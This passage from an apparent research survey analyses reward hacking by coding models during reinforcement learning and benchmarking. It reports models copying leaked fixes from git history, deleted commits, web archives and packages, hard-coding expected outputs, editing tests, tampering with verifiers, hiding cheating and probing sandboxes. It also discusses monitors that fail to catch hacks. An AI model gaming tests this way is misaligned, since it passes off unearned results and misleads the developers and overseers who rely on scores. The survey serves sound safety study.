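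The choice of environments also affects how far the result carries over to normal training. Suppose a policy passes 40% of the time, and looking for a weakness in the grader succeeds 90% of the time in a hackable environment and never in a secure one. If every environment is hackable, the average advantage of looking for a weakness, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. If only one environment in ten is hackable, it is 0.09 − 0.4 = −0.31, and training discourages the approach. A run with a few hackable environments could therefore discourage hacking rather than reinforce it more weakly than this run did. But a capable model may learn to recognize hackable environments and behave honestly in the rest, which would avoid the failures that discourage hacking.

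Qi and colleagues recommend that developers search their environments for loopholes, monitor training transcripts and use inoculation prompting in case some hacking still occurs. They expect hacking to become harder to remove as models improve.

### Hacks that smaller developers met

Poolside, which builds coding models, found a hack because its model scored suspiciously well on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bug fixes and features from real repositories. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the Laguna M.1 model's score jumped by 20% over a weekend during a reinforcement learning run. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump.

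The tasks came with the project's full version history, including commits made after the task's starting point. The model searched all of this history for words from the task description, found the commit with the official fix and read it. In one transcript this took three commands.

We can estimate what share of the passes were copied if we assume that the model's ability to solve problems without copying hadn't changed. If the score rose by 20 percentage points, it started at about 44%, and at least 31% of the passes after the jump were copied. If it rose by 20% in relative terms, it started at about 53%, and at least 17% were copied. These are lower bounds because the model may also have copied fixes to problems it could already solve.

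Poolside removed the later commits, and reviewers then found further hacks beneath the first:

- The model tried to download the project from GitHub and search its history there. Poolside blocked GitHub for the affected benchmarks, although other parts of the testing software needed it to install dependencies.
- It looked for the fix in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in published packages. In one case it tried to download a release of the same library to read the relevant function.

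Not all of these attempts succeeded, and some were hard to classify. In one run, the model found a small graphics program on the program author's website and used it as inspiration for a related task. This was hard to classify because looking up how someone solved a similar problem is a normal part of programming.

Poolside then added a prompt instruction that forbade copying task-specific solutions from the web or from other branches. This reduced hacking but didn't end it. The company is also building language-model judges for known hacks and reviews samples by hand to find new ones. Adams and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on the outcome is no longer enough.

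The jump took place during a training run but was measured on SWE-Bench Pro, so it doesn't show that the training tasks had the same leak. The model might have learned the search from leaky training tasks, or it might have learned a general habit of searching repositories that happened to reveal the answers on the benchmark.

Other developers have reported related hacks during training. The developer of GLM-5.2 described a model that learned to use command-line tools to fetch answer keys from a server. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported that Tmax, a smaller model, learned to tamper with the verifier. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6 described agents that downloaded the published fix.

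#### Mistakes that the training software forgave

A pass/fail reward reinforces some undesirable behaviour that doesn't help a response pass but occurs in one that does. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* gives an example from training agents to fix bugs. When an agent writes a malformed command, the software running the agent often returns a hint and lets it continue. If the agent later passes the tests, the training update also reinforces the malformed command.

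Snowflake trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 tasks to see whether it could learn them and keep solving them. Two public training recipes reached a reward of about 70% and then lost much of it. Snowflake then changed the rules so that a malformed command ended the attempt with a reward of zero. The reward rose to 74.5%, but training started to collapse in the 42nd pass through the tasks, as format problems appeared. The cause was a parser that still let malformed commands through by repairing them before the check. When Snowflake checked the model's raw output instead, training stopped collapsing and the reward held at around 80%.

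These malformed commands resemble the over-editing in *PreciseCoder* because, in both cases, a property that the test reward ignored changed during training until it became a problem. The commands aren't test hacks, though, and the repairs that contained them may have been genuine.

Snowflake also audited three public collections of training tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks accept at least one wrong patch. Removing these tasks or strengthening their tests improved held-out accuracy in runs that differed only in their data. This comparison shows that the weak tests reduced correctness, but not whether the policy had been learning deliberate hacks, accidental bugs or both.

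*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training framework released with safeguards to prevent reward hacking, and reports that reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. In Snowflake's tests, a 9-billion-parameter starting model, apparently the same one, scored 56.2% before reinforcement learning. Differences in testing setup can be about as large as the reported gain, so we can learn little about whose safeguards work by comparing benchmark scores across developers.

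Liquid AI said in October 2026 that it had caught one of its models gaming coding tests and that the model had then recognized its sandbox, according to *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* (Owen, 2026), which cites a report in The New Stack. Owen doesn't describe the exploit or the company's response, so the case can't yet be matched to a mechanism.

### What Anthropic's system cards record

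Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed a hack in the released model to reinforcement learning. In coding tasks, the model sometimes returned the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, or changed the tests to match its output. It usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed. Anthropic noticed the behaviour during training with an automated classifier and partly corrected it before release.

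This fits the pass-rate formula well. Special-casing has the greatest advantage where honest attempts rarely pass, and a model that tries it only after failing avoids most of the disadvantage of using it on easy problems. The behavior fits the idea of a universal hack only if the network learns special-casing as a single method, as may have happened in Deng and colleagues' runs.

The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, three months later, reported that hard-coding had fallen from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. Simple instructions reduced it much further in the new models but had often failed with the old one. The percentages are relative changes averaged over several tests that Anthropic chose because they were prone to hacks. They don't give the rate of hard-coding in training. A fall from 60% to 20% and a fall from 3% to 1% are both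 reductions of about 67%, but they would have quite different effects on what the policy practises.

Comparing cards over a longer period is harder because the measurements change. Liu and Hu (2026) compiled what 13 Anthropic cards report about reward hacking, from Claude 2 to Claude Mythos Preview. They found that Anthropic upgrades its monitoring with each generation, typically by having its best current model check the training of the next one.

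A better monitor can make hacking appear to rise when it is falling. For example, if one model hacks in 20% of responses and the monitor catches half of these hacks, the recorded rate is 10%. If the next model hacks in 15% of responses but a new monitor catches 90% of the hacks, the recorded rate is 13.5%. Readers could correct for this only if the developer also ran the new monitor on the old model's responses or published both monitors' error rates.

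The cards also mostly describe evaluations rather than training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from tests the company ran before deployment. Such tests can miss serious problems. In its later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment that severe. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution, which applies the idea behind ImpossibleBench to hacking computer systems.

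In the same assessment, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common across its production models. It hypothesizes, with some evidence, that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training are responsible. It found no single root cause for the incidents.

### Tests of finished models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the cheating. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

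OpenAI caught the cheating through its own monitoring and shared its findings. METR considered such obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people would notice worse problems too. But METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible hacks might have learned to evade detection.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, measured hacking by running models on SWE-bench tasks twice, once in a standard setup and once without access to the version history or the web. The difference between the two scores estimates how many passes depended on looking up the answer.

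| Model | Score lost in the strict setup, SWE-bench Multilingual | Score lost in the strict setup, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 7.5 points | 20.7 points |

Cursor's own model had the largest gap between its standard and strict scores on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor no longer treats the standard score as reliable for that model. GPT models generally had smaller gaps, which is surprising given METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing in the strict setup, despite its high hacking rate on *BAITBENCH*. Some of the score that models lost in the strict setup may also have come from legitimate uses of the web.

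#### Searching for an answer that isn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* tested whether models look for leaked fixes when none are available. It used 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read files but not change them, and had no network access. The researcher had removed all later commits from the version history. Each model attempted each task three times.

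The study sorts the attempts into three levels. At the lowest level, a model looks for commits made after the starting point, on other branches or online. At the middle level, it searches Git's internal storage for deleted commits. At the highest level, it searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox. The study doesn't count ordinary browsing of the history or remembering the fix from training.

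In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark built from an old version of a repository. It looked for the fix on another branch, among deleted commits, on the kernel's website and in cached packages, then stopped searching and followed the user's request. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. After every attempt failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

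The models differed widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, both MiniMax models made at least one recorded attempt on nine. Kimi K2.7 Code had only one recorded attempt, a search of installed packages during a task about a build failure, which the study describes as more likely to be ordinary engineering. No model made an attempt on the two simplest-sounding tasks, which were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file type to a list.

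The highest level is broad enough to include listing the folders where Linux keeps libraries and header files, which a programmer might do for good reasons. So the counts are better evidence of how widely a model searches than of how often it tries to cheat.

*Coding or Cheating?* used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and recorded no entries for it apart from the same package search. The study concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones. That is hard to accept given Cursor's result, in which Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell 14.1 points when the answers became unavailable. The agents in *Coding or Cheating?* were in a read-only planning mode, and the model may search less in that mode or when it has few signs that an answer exists.

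According to the study, models learned this search in training environments that leaked their answers. This is an inference, since the study compares finished models and has no checkpoints from before reinforcement learning. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero has the same limitation. Models could also have learned to search version histories from ordinary programming sessions, where this is often appropriate, and could have learned how researchers build benchmarks from web pages about them. Training one model on repositories with leaked fixes and another on cleaned copies would test the claim directly.

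### Why looking for the answer is hard to train away

The earlier formulas treat a response as either a hack or an honest attempt. An agent that takes many steps can do both, as GLM-5.3 Flash did when it searched for the fix and then wrote its own. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that executing code lets agents interact with their environment very flexibly, which gives them many unintended ways to solve a task.

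The following calculation, which is not a published result, extends the pass-rate formula to such agents. Suppose a search finds the answer with probability a, and the agent otherwise makes an honest attempt that passes at rate rG. The agent then passes at rate

a + (1 − a) × rG

This exceeds the honest pass rate by a(1 − rG), which is never negative. The policy loses the whole reward when an early exit fails, but a failed search uses only a few commands. The table assumes the search succeeds 5% of the time. It compares a reward with no penalty for the extra steps to one that deducts 0.02 for them.

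| Honest pass rate | Gain from searching first | Gain after a deduction of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.040 | +0.020 |
| 50% | +0.025 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.005 | −0.015 |

Searching for a way to cheat raises the expected reward on hard tasks even if the search rarely succeeds, but on easy tasks a small penalty per step is enough to make searching lower it. This agrees with *Coding or Cheating?*, where attempts to cheat were more common on harder tasks.

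When a developer removes the leaked answers, a falls to zero and the test reward stops reinforcing searching for them. It doesn't discourage searching either, because an agent that searches first passes as often as one that doesn't. The habit could therefore survive in a cleaned environment unless another reward term penalizes it. Poolside's later findings are consistent with this, though its model could still reach the web and may sometimes have found an answer there.

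### Where the reports disagree with the formulas

OpenAI and Anthropic report that hacking becomes more of a problem as models become better programmers. The pass-rate formula suggests that it should decline, because honest attempts pass more often. One likely reason for the difference is that developers replace solved tasks with harder ones. A reliable hack's advantage shrinks as the policy's pass rate rises, but it doesn't shrink if the developer keeps adding harder tasks to hold the pass rate near 50%. Stronger models also find and carry out exploits that weaker ones would have failed at, which raises rH.

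EleutherAI's runs are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning on flawed graders doesn't always lead to hacking, since hacking emerged slowly or not at all. Companies have little reason to write about runs in which they find nothing unusual, so published reports probably overstate how often hacks take over. EleutherAI lists as an open question whether removing only the easy exploits stops hacking from emerging. After Poolside closed an easy exploit, its model tried harder ones, but that model had already learned to look for exploits.

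Most of the formulas can't be checked against production runs because they need numbers that developers seldom publish.

| Number | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Hack share among passing responses, step by step | Whether a hack grew from a small share or was common from the start |
| Share of training tasks on which the hack works | Whether the hack spread because the same exploit passed across many tasks |
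| Honest pass rate on those tasks | Whether the hack won by passing more often |
| Size of any penalty, with the detector's error rates | Whether a detected hack still earned more than an honest attempt |

The Poolside post gives none of these numbers. The summary by Qi and colleagues gives the number of environments but no curve of hack rates or breakdown by type of hack.

Without the missing numbers, it is also harder to interpret a report that a developer fixed a hack. Suppose two policies learn the same early exit, which reaches 2% of responses in the first run and 90% in the second before the developer closes the loophole. The first policy has still trained mostly on honest attempts. Only 10% of the second policy's responses are honest attempts, so nearly all its responses fail once the loophole closes. Its few honest passes then get large advantages, so it may recover, but it has to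 relearn on tasks where many groups contain no pass. Both developers could truthfully write that their model learned to exit early and that they patched the environment.
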